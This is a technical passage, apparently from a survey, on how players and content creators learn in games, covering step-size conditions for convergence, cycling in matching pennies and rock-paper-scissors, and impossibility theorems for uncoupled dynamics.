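| Step size | First step from $(1,0)$ | Squared distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
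| 0.2 | $(0.8, -0.4)$ | Falls by 20% at every step |
| 0.4 | $(0.6, -0.8)$ | Stays at 1 forever |
| 0.5 | $(0.5, -1)$ | Grows by 25% at every step |

With a step size of 0.2, the creators cut their distance from equilibrium to a tenth in 21 steps.

Larger improvements can cycle in this game, even if the creators take turns. Suppose both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, and play starts at $(1,1)$. Creator 2's best response is −1, creator 1 then follows to −1, creator 2 returns to 1, and creator 1 follows again. Each move raises the mover's utility by 4, so no reasonable threshold would stop the cycle. Best responses made in turn always converge for Cournot firms, but in this game only small steps converge.

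In other games, the bound is lower than necessary. For ten Cournot firms with $b = 1$, $m$ is 1 and $L$ is 11, so the bound on the step size is 0.017, while the true limit is 0.18.

The bound also shows that the last iterate converges in some publishers' games. For two publishers on a line with the score $2 - t$, squared distance and $\lambda = 0.5$, $m$ is 1 and $L$ is below 2.6. If both follow their gradients with any fixed step size up to 0.29, the documents themselves, not just their averages, converge to the equilibrium. This may help explain why the documents converged in the simulations of Madmon and colleagues, although their publishers used a more elaborate learning rule.

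### When the gradient is noisy

Creators who estimate their gradient from a sample of users will get it slightly wrong each time. With a fixed step size, these errors keep pushing them away from equilibrium. If the steps shrink over time in a strongly monotone game, the average squared distance from equilibrium can fall in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (2026) extends the analysis of these games to errors that are sometimes extreme and persist from one step to the next.

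Two papers from 2026 cover a wider class that allows many equilibria. Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*, consider games with a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

$$\langle x'-x,\; v(x')-v(x)\rangle \le -\gamma\,\|v(x')-v(x)\|^2.$$

In a co-coercive game, the joint gradient need not change when the profile changes, but any change in the gradient must partly oppose the move. Every strongly monotone game with a Lipschitz gradient is co-coercive, and every co-coercive game is monotone.

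For example, two creators might have utilities $-\tfrac12x_1^2 - x_1x_2$ and $-\tfrac12x_2^2 - x_1x_2$. Both gradients equal $-(x_1+x_2)$, so every profile with $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ is an equilibrium. The creators always move by the same amount, so they end up at $(1,-1)$ if they start at $(3,1)$ and at $(2,-2)$ if they start at $(5,1)$.

Without noise, a step of size $\eta$ in a co-coercive game lowers the squared distance to any equilibrium by at least $\eta(2\gamma-\eta)\|v(x)\|^2$, so play converges to an equilibrium for every fixed step size below $2\gamma$. For Cournot firms, this bound is $2/(b(n+1))$, which is the exact limit on the step size.

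Chandak and colleagues proved that, with noise, the last iterate converges to the set of equilibria with probability 1. They measure progress by the mean squared length of the joint gradient, which is zero only at equilibrium. If the step size at time $t$ is proportional to $t^{-2/3}$, this measure is at most of order $\log t/t^{1/3}$. These results hold even if the variance of the noise grows with the square of the creators' actions.

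Seven months later, Tamizholi, Chandak and Singh (2026) improved this rate in *Optimal Last-Iterate Bounds for Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximation*. In the table, $\delta$ can be any small positive number.

| Variance of the noise | Best step size at time $t$ | Mean squared gradient, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks to zero at equilibrium | $t^{-\delta}$ | $1/t^{1-\delta}$ |
| Stays below a constant | $t^{-1/2}$ | $(\log t)^2/\sqrt t$ |
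| Can grow with the square of the actions | $t^{-(1/2+\delta)}$ | $1/t^{1/2-\delta}$ |

Constants and logarithms aside, reducing the mean squared gradient to 0.01 takes a million steps under the earlier bound and about 10,000 under the new bounds for noise that does not vanish. For the class of problems that Tamizholi and colleagues study, this method cannot do better, except by logarithmic factors, if its steps shrink as a power of $t$.

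In the last row, the squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum, or the mean squared gradient can grow without limit. In the game with equilibria along $x_1+x_2=0$, nothing pulls the creators back if noise carries them along that line. The noise grows as they drift farther, and it then pushes them off the line as well. A strongly monotone game has no such line. It has only one equilibrium, and the pull towards it grows with distance.

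These rates assume that actions have no limits, so they do not directly cover publishers confined to a cube. They also do not extend to all monotone games, because plain gradient play never converges in some of them. Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, prove that a modified method converges in monotone games, with or without limits on actions. This method also pulls the players back towards their starting point, more weakly over time.

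### Creators who cannot see the slope

A video creator can see how a video performed but not the gradient of its performance. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, model such creators with a procedure called Local Better Response:

1. The creator draws a random direction.
2. The creator compares the utility of the current content with the utility of content a distance $\eta$ away in that direction.
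3. If the new content is at least as good, the creator moves to it, then projects back to the allowed set if necessary. Otherwise the creator stays put.

The moves are not always strictly better responses, because the creator also accepts ties and makes the comparison before the projection, and the projection could lower utility.

Unlike publishers with a fixed list of directions, these creators will eventually try something close to every direction. But random trials gain less on average than gradient steps of the same length. For short steps, the average gain per trial is about 32% of the gradient step's gain in two dimensions and 7% in 32 dimensions.

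Yao and colleagues say that if the procedure converges, it must reach a local Nash equilibrium, where no creator can gain by a small enough change. With a fixed step size this is only approximately true, because a creator close to a peak may overshoot it whichever way they step, as the web publishers did.

### A trap at the centre

A local equilibrium can be far from a true one. In an example from Yao and colleagues, one user is at $(0,0)$ and four others are at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The relevance of a piece of content to a user is 2 minus the distance between them, or zero if that is negative. For each user, the platform takes the three most relevant of five creators and picks one by softmax. Each creator's reward is the relevance of their content to the users they reach.

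Users would be well served if each creator chose a different user. In the simulation, the five creators started between the central user and the one at $(1,0)$. Two instead ended up at the centre, one at each of the users at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the fifth between the remaining two users.

The profile with one creator per user, which the paper describes as an equilibrium, cannot be one at the stated softmax temperature of 10, which gives the three selected creators almost equal chances. Four creators would tie for the central user's last two places, and any left out could get in by moving slightly towards the centre. At a temperature of 0.1, which the paper uses in its other simulations, such a move would gain almost nothing, so the profile is very nearly an equilibrium.

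At that temperature, we can calculate what one of the two central creators would earn by moving towards the neglected user at $(-1,0)$, with the fifth creator at $(-0.5,-0.5)$:

| Distance moved | Utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.40 |

A creator who makes a short move away from the centre loses the central user to the other creator before winning a new user. A creator who tries steps of 0.2 therefore stays at the centre, although a jump of 1 would almost double their utility. After that jump, the fifth creator would gain by moving to the last neglected user, and each user would then have their own creator.

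Concave games have no such traps. Yao and colleagues prove that the softmax game has a unique equilibrium if the platform considers every creator for every user, pays for exposure alone, and measures relevance with a function that satisfies a curvature condition. The condition holds if the softmax score is concave in the content for every user, the same property Madmon and colleagues require.

A platform can also try to make poor local equilibria less attractive to creators. When Yao and colleagues halved the reward for reaching the central user, two of the three creators who had gathered there left for the neglected users. They then tested a related idea for three weeks on a large short-video platform by showing new videos more widely to user groups with low satisfaction. Likes per view rose by 1.13%. This is only weak evidence that creators left local equilibria, because the change also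 affected which existing videos people saw.

### Noisy rewards and the noise floor

Creators also have to judge each trial from a limited number of views. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding the Recommender*, study a single creator who compares noisy rewards for two versions of the content and keeps the one that appears better. The true reward $R$ depends on $k$ features of the content, and its gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$. Each trial changes the content by a distance $r$, and each observed reward has a random error with standard deviation $\xi$.

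If a change truly improves the reward by $\Delta$, and $\Delta$ is small compared with the noise, the creator accepts it with probability of about

$$\frac12 + \frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt\pi\,\xi}.$$

The creator thus accepts nearly half of all harmful changes. Near a peak, random changes do harm on average, because the reward curves downwards in every direction. Combining the two effects, the expected improvement per trial is at least about

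$$\frac{r^2\,\|\nabla R\|^2}{2\sqrt\pi\,\xi k} - \frac{L r^2}{4}.$$

The first term is what the creator gains by accepting good changes slightly more often than bad ones, and the second is the most that curvature can cost. They cancel when

$$\|\nabla R\|^2 = \frac{\sqrt\pi}{2}\,L\,\xi\,k.$$

Liu and colleagues conclude that the average squared gradient is bounded by one term that shrinks as the number of trials grows and another, of order $L\xi k$, that does not. They call the second term the noise floor.

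An upper bound alone does not prove that the creator stalls, but the floor does exist in at least one simple case. If the reward curves equally in every direction around its peak, the creator keeps moving around the peak, with an average reward about $0.44\,\xi k$ below the maximum. With three features and an error of 0.05, the shortfall is about 0.07.

The step length $r$ does not appear in the floor. A creator who follows a noisy gradient can reduce the effect of the noise by taking shorter steps, but a creator who compares two versions cannot, because shorter steps also make the versions more similar. The comparison then becomes less informative, which cancels the benefit of making smaller mistakes.

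Liu and colleagues infer that creators cannot refine their content further until the platform reduces the noise. Creators could also reduce the noise themselves by testing each version more often. Averaging 100 independent readings of each version cuts the error, and therefore the floor, to a tenth. However, competitors may change their content while the creator is collecting the readings.

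## Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors under gradient steps

In a strongly monotone game, players who follow their gradients reach equilibrium if their steps are short enough, but in matching pennies no fixed step size is short enough. The equilibrium neither attracts nor repels players who adjust continuously, so when players move in finite steps, their update rule determines whether they approach it, circle it or move away.

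Suppose the row player shows heads with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$. Let $x = 2p-1$ and $y = 2q-1$, so each runs from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). The row player's expected payoff is $xy$, and the column player's is $-xy$. Theorists often let $x$ and $y$ be any real numbers. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, where each player shows heads half the time. Xue and Bailey (2026), in *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent*, point out that nobody needs a learning rule to solve such a game, but it is a useful test case because larger zero-sum games behave like it near an equilibrium, once the players have settled on which actions to use.

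### Circles and spirals

The row player's gradient is $y$ and the column player's is $-x$. If both adjust continuously, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2) = 2xy - 2xy = 0.$$

The players' strategies circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, completing a loop every $2\pi$ units of time. This is a smooth version of the four-move cycle in pure actions.

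Now let both players take steps of size $h$ at the same time:

$$x^+ = x + hy, \qquad y^+ = y - hx.$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$(x^+)^2 + (y^+)^2 = (1+h^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With $h = 0.1$, they are 1.64 times as far away after 100 steps. The distance grows because the joint gradient points along the tangent to the circle, and any straight step along a tangent ends outside the circle.

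Shorter steps slow the drift but don't stop it. With 1,000 steps of 0.01, the players cover about the same stretch of the circle, and their distance from equilibrium grows by 5%. If step $t$ has size $1/t$, the distance never exceeds 1.92 times its starting value, but the players keep circling forever.

The average also diverges in the unconstrained game. Adding up the row player's moves gives $x^T - x^0 = h\sum_t y^t$, so the average of $y$ over $T$ steps is $(x^T-x^0)/(hT)$. If the players start at $(1,0)$ with $h=0.1$, their average profile is about 0.26 from equilibrium after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps the players themselves are 145 away, so their average is 1.4 away. Probabilities can't grow like this because they are bounded. Xue and Bailey cite a 2019 result that when two players have two actions each and must choose valid probabilities, the average approaches equilibrium for any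 fixed step size, with an error of order $1/\sqrt T$.

### Taking turns

Suppose instead that the column player waits to see the row player's new position:

$$x^+ = x + hy, \qquad y^+ = y - hx^+.$$

Multiplying out shows that $x^2 + y^2 + hxy$ stays constant. For $h < 2$, this keeps the players on an ellipse around the equilibrium. From $(1,0)$ with $h = 0.1$, their distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.98 and 1.03. The steps still overshoot in two quadrants, but they bring the players closer in the other two, and the errors cancel. At $h = 2$ the ellipse becomes a pair of parallel lines, so the players can move arbitrarily far from the equilibrium.

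The average now converges because the players stay within bounds. After $T$ steps of size $h$, each coordinate of the average is within about $2/(hT)$ of zero. With $h = 0.1$, this bound is 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 1,000.

Alternating steps are better responses in the strict sense. When the row player moves, the column player's strategy stays fixed, and the move raises the row player's utility by $hy^2$. The same holds for the column player. Play is therefore an improvement path that never ends and never gets closer to the equilibrium.

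### Looking ahead

In the extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, both players first make a tentative step to $\hat x = x+hy$ and $\hat y = y - hx$. They measure their gradients there, return to where they were, and take the real step using the new gradients:

$$x^+ = x + h\hat y = (1-h^2)x + hy, \qquad y^+ = y - h\hat x = (1-h^2)y - hx.$$

The squared distance is now multiplied by $1 - h^2 + h^4$ at each step, which is below 1 whenever $h<1$. After 100 steps of size 0.1, the players are at 0.61 times their original distance. They move closer because the gradient at the tentative point has turned further round the circle, so it points slightly inwards from the original point. The best step size is $\sqrt{1/2}$, which reduces the distance by 13% per step.

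An extragradient step can lower the mover's utility against the opponent's current action, because the mover responds to a forecast of the opponent's action. At $(1, 0.05)$ with $h = 0.1$, the row player's gradient is positive, but the tentative step takes $y$ to −0.05, so the row player's real step reduces $x$ by 0.005. The row player would lose 0.00025 from this step if the column player stayed at 0.05.

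The optimistic gradient method uses the previous gradient instead of a trial step. The row player moves by $2hy^t - hy^{t-1}$, in effect assuming that the gradient will change as much in the next step as it did in the last. If the players count their first gradient twice, they also end up at 0.61 times their original distance after 100 steps of 0.1. In this game the method converges for $h$ up to about 0.58.

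Implicit methods use the gradient at the point where the players will end up, which they must find by solving an equation. A fully implicit step divides the distance by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$, exactly reversing the growth under simultaneous steps. Xue and Bailey propose the implicit midpoint step, which averages the current and the future gradient:

$$x^+ = x + h\,\frac{y+y^+}{2}, \qquad y^+ = y - h\,\frac{x+x^+}{2}.$$

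This step rotates the players by an angle of $2\arctan(h/2)$ and leaves their distance from equilibrium unchanged for any step size $h$. The last iterate therefore never converges, but the average does, and $h$ needs no tuning. A very long step turns the players almost halfway round the circle, so the first two points lie nearly opposite each other. Their average lies at $1/\sqrt{1+h^2/4}$ of the starting distance from equilibrium, or about 2% at $h = 100$.

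| Step rule | Distance after 100 steps of 0.1 | Does the last iterate converge? | Is every move a better response to the opponent's current action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | No | Yes |
| Alternating | 0.98 to 1.03 | No | Yes |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | Yes, if $h<1$ | No |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | Yes, if $h<0.58$ | No |
| Fully implicit | 0.61 | Yes, for any $h$ | No |
| Implicit midpoint | 1 | No | No |

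Better responses can converge in this game if the steps have the right lengths. From $(-1,1)$, the players could move to $(0.5,1)$, $(0.5,-0.5)$, $(-0.25,-0.5)$ and $(-0.25,0.25)$, and continue in the same way. Each move raises the mover's utility, and the players spiral in to zero. But the players have to know where zero is to choose these lengths, and a gradient does not contain that information.

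Xue and Bailey compared their midpoint method with alternating and optimistic steps on random games in which each player chooses 20 numbers. After 3,000 steps, the length of the joint gradient at the average profile was 0.005 for midpoint steps, 0.024 for alternating steps and 0.075 for optimistic steps. The setup favours the midpoint method, because they set the other two step sizes using 20 as an upper bound on the norm of the payoff matrix, although random matrices of this kind usually have a norm of about 5. The largest steps they tried for those two methods worked best, so even larger ones might have done better. Judging optimistic steps by their average also ignores their main advantage, that the last iterate converges.

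The midpoint method also requires more from the players, who must each know the whole payoff matrix and invert another matrix built from it. In a game with probabilities, they would have to repeat the inversion whenever an action dropped out of use or came back. Xue and Bailey suggest using another method until the set of actions in use stops changing.

### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights keep probabilities between 0 and 1 without any projection, but with a constant step they have the same flaw as simultaneous gradient steps. Let $a$ and $b$ be the logarithms of the players' odds of showing heads, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. In matching pennies, the exponential version of the rule with learning rate $\eta$ is

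$$a^+ = a + 2\eta(2q-1), \qquad b^+ = b - 2\eta(2p-1).$$

Near the equilibrium this is almost the same as a simultaneous gradient step of size $\eta$. Farther out, the curves that the players follow in continuous time are no longer circles. They are the level curves of

$$H = -\tfrac12\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big) - \tfrac12\ln\big(4q(1-q)\big),$$

which is zero at the equilibrium and infinite where either player is certain to choose one side. As a function of $a$ and $b$, $H$ is strictly convex. A finite step goes along the tangent to a level curve, so it always ends on a higher one.

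Yun Kuen Cheung proved in 2018 that this happens at every constant step size in a broad class of games, including all two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action. Play approaches the boundary of the set of mixed profiles, where some action has probability zero. Replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of the rule, stays away from the boundary in these games. So even if the step is small enough to follow the continuous process closely for a while, the long-run behaviour is different.

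Looking ahead also helps here. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* analyses a method that uses a very large learning rate for the tentative step and a small one for the real step. The tentative strategy is then nearly a best response. If the game has a unique equilibrium and the small rate is small enough, the players' combined gain from deviating shrinks geometrically, at a speed that depends on the game. The paper also proves that the method lacks the no-regret property, so it protects players less against an arbitrary opponent.

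### Rock-paper-scissors in finite steps

Finite steps can also turn an attracting equilibrium into a repelling one. In *Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, Bednarik and Hofbauer (2017) study a large population in which everyone plays rock, paper or scissors. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. At each step, a randomly chosen fraction $h/(1+h)$ of the population switches to the best response to the current mix, rather than following a gradient.

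In continuous time the population converges to the equilibrium, with one third on each action. This follows because the payoff of the best action against the current mix shrinks as $e^{-t}$ and is zero only at the equilibrium.

The equilibrium repels at every finite step size. A gradient shrinks near an equilibrium, but here the same share of people switches however small the advantage of switching. Close to the equilibrium, everyone who switches picks the same action, so the population overshoots. After a step from any mix other than the equilibrium, at least one action has a share of at most $1/(3(1+h))$, so the population cannot get arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

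Suppose half the population switches to the best response at each step, which means $h = 1$. If the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7, the best response is paper. After the switch the shares are 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7, so the best response is scissors. One more step gives 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the next restores the original mix.

A cycle of three steps like this exists for every $h$. As the steps shrink, longer cycles appear too, with one of six steps once fewer than about 61% of people switch each time, one of nine below 31% and one of twelve below 18%. The shorter cycles remain. Except at the exact step sizes where a cycle first appears, each cycle attracts the population from nearby, so the starting mix determines which cycle the population ends up in.

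All of these cycles lie in a triangular band around the equilibrium. Where exactly a third of the population plays rock and paper is more common than scissors, the share of paper exceeds one third by about $h/3$ at the band's inner edge and $\sqrt{h/3}$ at its outer edge. With $h = 0.01$, the exact distances are 0.3 and 5.3 percentage points. Cutting $h$ to a quarter only roughly halves the outer distance. Smaller steps thus keep the population closer to equilibrium, but they make its path harder to predict.

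With finite steps, the equilibrium still repels when a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, although it then attracts under all the standard continuous-time dynamics. Bednarik and Hofbauer argue that finite steps match laboratory evidence better than continuous time does. In experiments by Timothy Cason and colleagues, people kept oscillating around the equilibrium whether or not continuous-time theory predicted convergence, though the swings were larger in games where it did not.

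### Regret matching that settles

The strongest poker programs are based on a rule called regret matching. For each action, a player keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the player did, and chooses actions with probability proportional to their positive totals. The rule's guarantees apply to the player's average strategy, and in some games with three actions per player the current strategy never converges.

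Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, study a version of regret matching with an extragradient step. They prove that its last iterate converges to a single Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, even if the game has several equilibria. The method doesn't require choosing a step size. New regrets change the strategy less when the vector of accumulated regrets is already long, so one divided by the vector's length acts as the step size. This length never decreases, and they show that it has a finite limit, so the step size converges to a positive value.

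Near a unique equilibrium, convergence is geometric if that final step size, multiplied by the largest singular value of a matrix of payoffs for the actions in use, is less than 1. The extragradient limit of $h<1$ for the game with utilities $xy$ and $-xy$ has the same form. The theorem does not guarantee that the final step size will be small enough, but in Li and Huang's simulations of 216 random games, it was in all 184 where they could measure it.

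Players using this method must learn what each of their actions would have earned against the opponent's tentative strategy and against the real one. They do not need the opponent's payoff function.

### Learning from payoffs alone

Players may see only the payoff of the strategy they used. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this case in zero-sum games where each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set and payoffs are linear in each player's choice. Players do not observe the opponent's actions or know the opponent's options.

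The method builds on Cai, Luo and colleagues' technique for making the last iterate converge when the average does. In the background, each player runs a learning rule whose average output converges. The player uses that average as their actual strategy, so the last iterate converges too.

Play proceeds in phases, and phase $t$ lasts about $t^3$ rounds. The player uses the running average exactly in about half of these rounds and mixes in a test strategy with weight $1/t^2$ in the rest. The player compares payoffs from the two kinds of round to estimate how much the test strategies are worth, then feeds these estimates to the background rule. After $t$ phases, about $t^4/4$ rounds have passed and the error is of order $1/t$. The error after $T$ rounds is therefore of order $T^{-1/4}$, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the number of dimensions, so halving it takes about 16 times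 as many rounds.

Under a related kind of feedback, where players draw pure actions at random and see the resulting payoff, the best previous rate was $T^{-1/5}$, and no method can beat $T^{-1/3}$. These players learn from their own payoffs, but they are not greedy, because they stay close to one strategy for a whole phase even when they could gain by leaving it. The guarantee holds only if both players follow the method.

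### Step sizes near a pure equilibrium

Fixed-size steps have trouble converging to mixed equilibria. Even simple rules converge to a strict pure equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone loses, if they start near enough, though it remains to be determined which starting points are near enough.

*Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test for convergence that uses both players' payoffs and the starting point. One example adds a fourth action, "coordinate", to rock-paper-scissors. Both players get 2 if both coordinate and nothing if only one does. Otherwise a win is worth 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0. The row player initially coordinates with probability 10% and the column player with probability 96%. The column player at first becomes less likely to coordinate, because the row player rarely does. But the row player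 moves towards coordinating fast enough to make up for this, and both end up coordinating.

Hirota also proves that multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate of at most about 0.06 reach the same equilibrium from this start. That limit is conservative, since in simulations where players responded to each other's randomly drawn actions, 94.5% of 4,000 runs reached the equilibrium at a rate of 1, and all did at rates up to 0.1.

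The test can miss starting points that do lead to equilibrium. In random games with two actions per player, it identified all of them. With six actions, at least 57% of starting points led to the chosen equilibrium, but the strongest version of the test identified only 0.7%. The learning rule is still selfish improvement, because players need to know only their own payoffs and every update shifts probability towards actions that currently do better. Applying the test also requires the opponent's payoffs.

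### No uncoupled rule works in every game

The methods that converge in zero-sum games rely on the players having exactly opposed interests. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether any rule could converge in all games. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on other players' payoff functions. Better responses, best responses and gradient play are all uncoupled.

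Their theorem makes no assumption that players try to improve. It covers every uncoupled rule that

- runs in continuous time;
- is deterministic and smooth;
- depends only on the current strategies, with no other memory.

No such rule converges to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. Convergence here also requires that small deviations close to the equilibrium die out exponentially.

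One of their proofs uses a three-player game by James Jordan in which each player has two actions. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time.

Suppose player 1 chooses the first action with probability 0.51 while the others stay at 0.5. Player 1's probabilities determine whether player 3 is indifferent, so a slight change to player 3's payoffs would make this profile the equilibrium. A convergent rule would then have to keep player 1's probability at 0.51. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also keep it there in the original game. The same argument holds for 0.49 or any other value close to 0.5. Therefore, while the others stay at 0.5, the rate at which player 1's probability changes does not depend on its own value near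 0.5. The same argument applies to the other two players.

At the equilibrium, the matrix of derivatives of the players' speeds has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Deviations die out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The sum would then be negative, so the rule cannot converge.

In a zero-sum game, a player can work out the opponent's payoffs from their own, so the theorem does not apply. Hart and Mas-Colell give two-player potential games as another exception.

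### A loop of equilibria

Uncoupledness is a strong restriction. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem without it in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*. The theorem covers rules that run in continuous time or in steps, and the rules may use everyone's payoffs. The next profile must be a continuous, deterministic function of the current one, and players at an equilibrium must stay there.

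They also use a demanding definition of convergence. There must be a continuous function of the profile that falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium and takes the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another. Their counterexample is this game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

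Six cells are pure equilibria: top left, top right, middle right, middle centre, bottom centre and bottom left. Each shares a row or column with the next, and the last shares a column with the first. Any mixture of two neighbours is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

If a rule converged in this sense, it would carry the entire set of mixed profiles into a thin tube around the loop. This tube is shaped like a ring, with a hole in the middle. The set of profiles has no hole, and a continuous process of this kind cannot create one, so no such rule exists.

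The loop comes from exact ties in the payoffs, which almost all games lack. Milionis and colleagues therefore extend the result to approximate equilibria. For some fixed $\varepsilon$, games that admit no convergent rule have positive probability when payoffs are random. This version requires players to stay put at every $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, which is a much stronger requirement because some players could still gain by moving.

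### When the obstacle is computation

For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges, which is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) note that this rule leads to an equilibrium from every starting point, even in the game with the loop. It fails only the stricter definition of convergence.

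The rule makes no sense as a model of learning, because players must already have found the equilibrium to follow it. Biggar and colleagues make this objection precise. A computer can quickly find any equilibrium on a given straight line through the set of mixed profiles, so anyone who could quickly compute the direction of a single step could use that line to find the equilibrium quickly. But finding an equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems like PLS, and researchers generally believe that no fast algorithm for it exists.

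Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if some rule converged to equilibrium in every game and each of its steps were quick to compute, then every PPAD problem would have a fast solution. This does not follow directly from the difficulty of finding equilibria, because the rule could take exponentially many steps. They prove a weaker result, that PPAD would lie inside PLS if such a rule came with a quickly computable function that improved at every step until play reached equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium would then be a local search problem, as it is in congestion games. Most researchers think both consequences are false.

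The conjecture remains open, and Biggar and colleagues explain why the usual kind of proof is unlikely to settle it. Such a proof would query a supposed convergent rule at various profiles and use the answers to compute an equilibrium. But the rule could return a tiny step at every query that could have been computed without it, so the answers would add no information.

### Randomness, memory and weaker goals

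Both impossibility theorems assume deterministic rules, so they do not apply to randomized ones. Milionis and colleagues point out that players who keep jumping to a random profile will eventually come as close as they like to an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long and they need not stay there.

A little memory can solve that problem when a pure equilibrium exists. Hart and Mas-Colell prove in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that random experimentation and recall of the last two periods are enough for an uncoupled rule to converge with probability 1. A player repeats their action if no one's action changed between the two periods and their own was a best response. Otherwise, the player chooses at random. Once the players happen to play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, they all keep playing it. At any other profile, at least one player keeps experimenting.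 As on satisficing paths, players may switch to actions that lower their payoffs, and in a large game the search may take a very long time.

Memory without randomness is a less certain way around the theorem of Milionis and colleagues. They say that the theorem still holds, under further assumptions, if whatever players remember is treated as part of the current state. They leave open how far it applies to optimistic methods, which remember the previous gradient.

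Players can also aim for a correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. A mediator draws an action profile from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own action, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Under some uncoupled rules, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game. Regret matching led to one of the first such rules. Hart and Mas-Colell remark that there must be some coordination "either in the equilibrium concept or in the dynamic".

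However, only the frequencies converge. In matching pennies, the players repeat the four-move cycle forever, visiting every profile equally often, and those frequencies are a correlated equilibrium.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, give up equilibrium as the goal and instead describe a game by the sets of profiles to which a given learning rule can keep returning if we allow arbitrarily small errors. Play always approaches such a set, but the set may be too large to be a useful prediction. For example, under continuous gradient play with utilities $xy$ and $-xy$, small errors can carry the players from any circle to any other, so every profile belongs to the same set.
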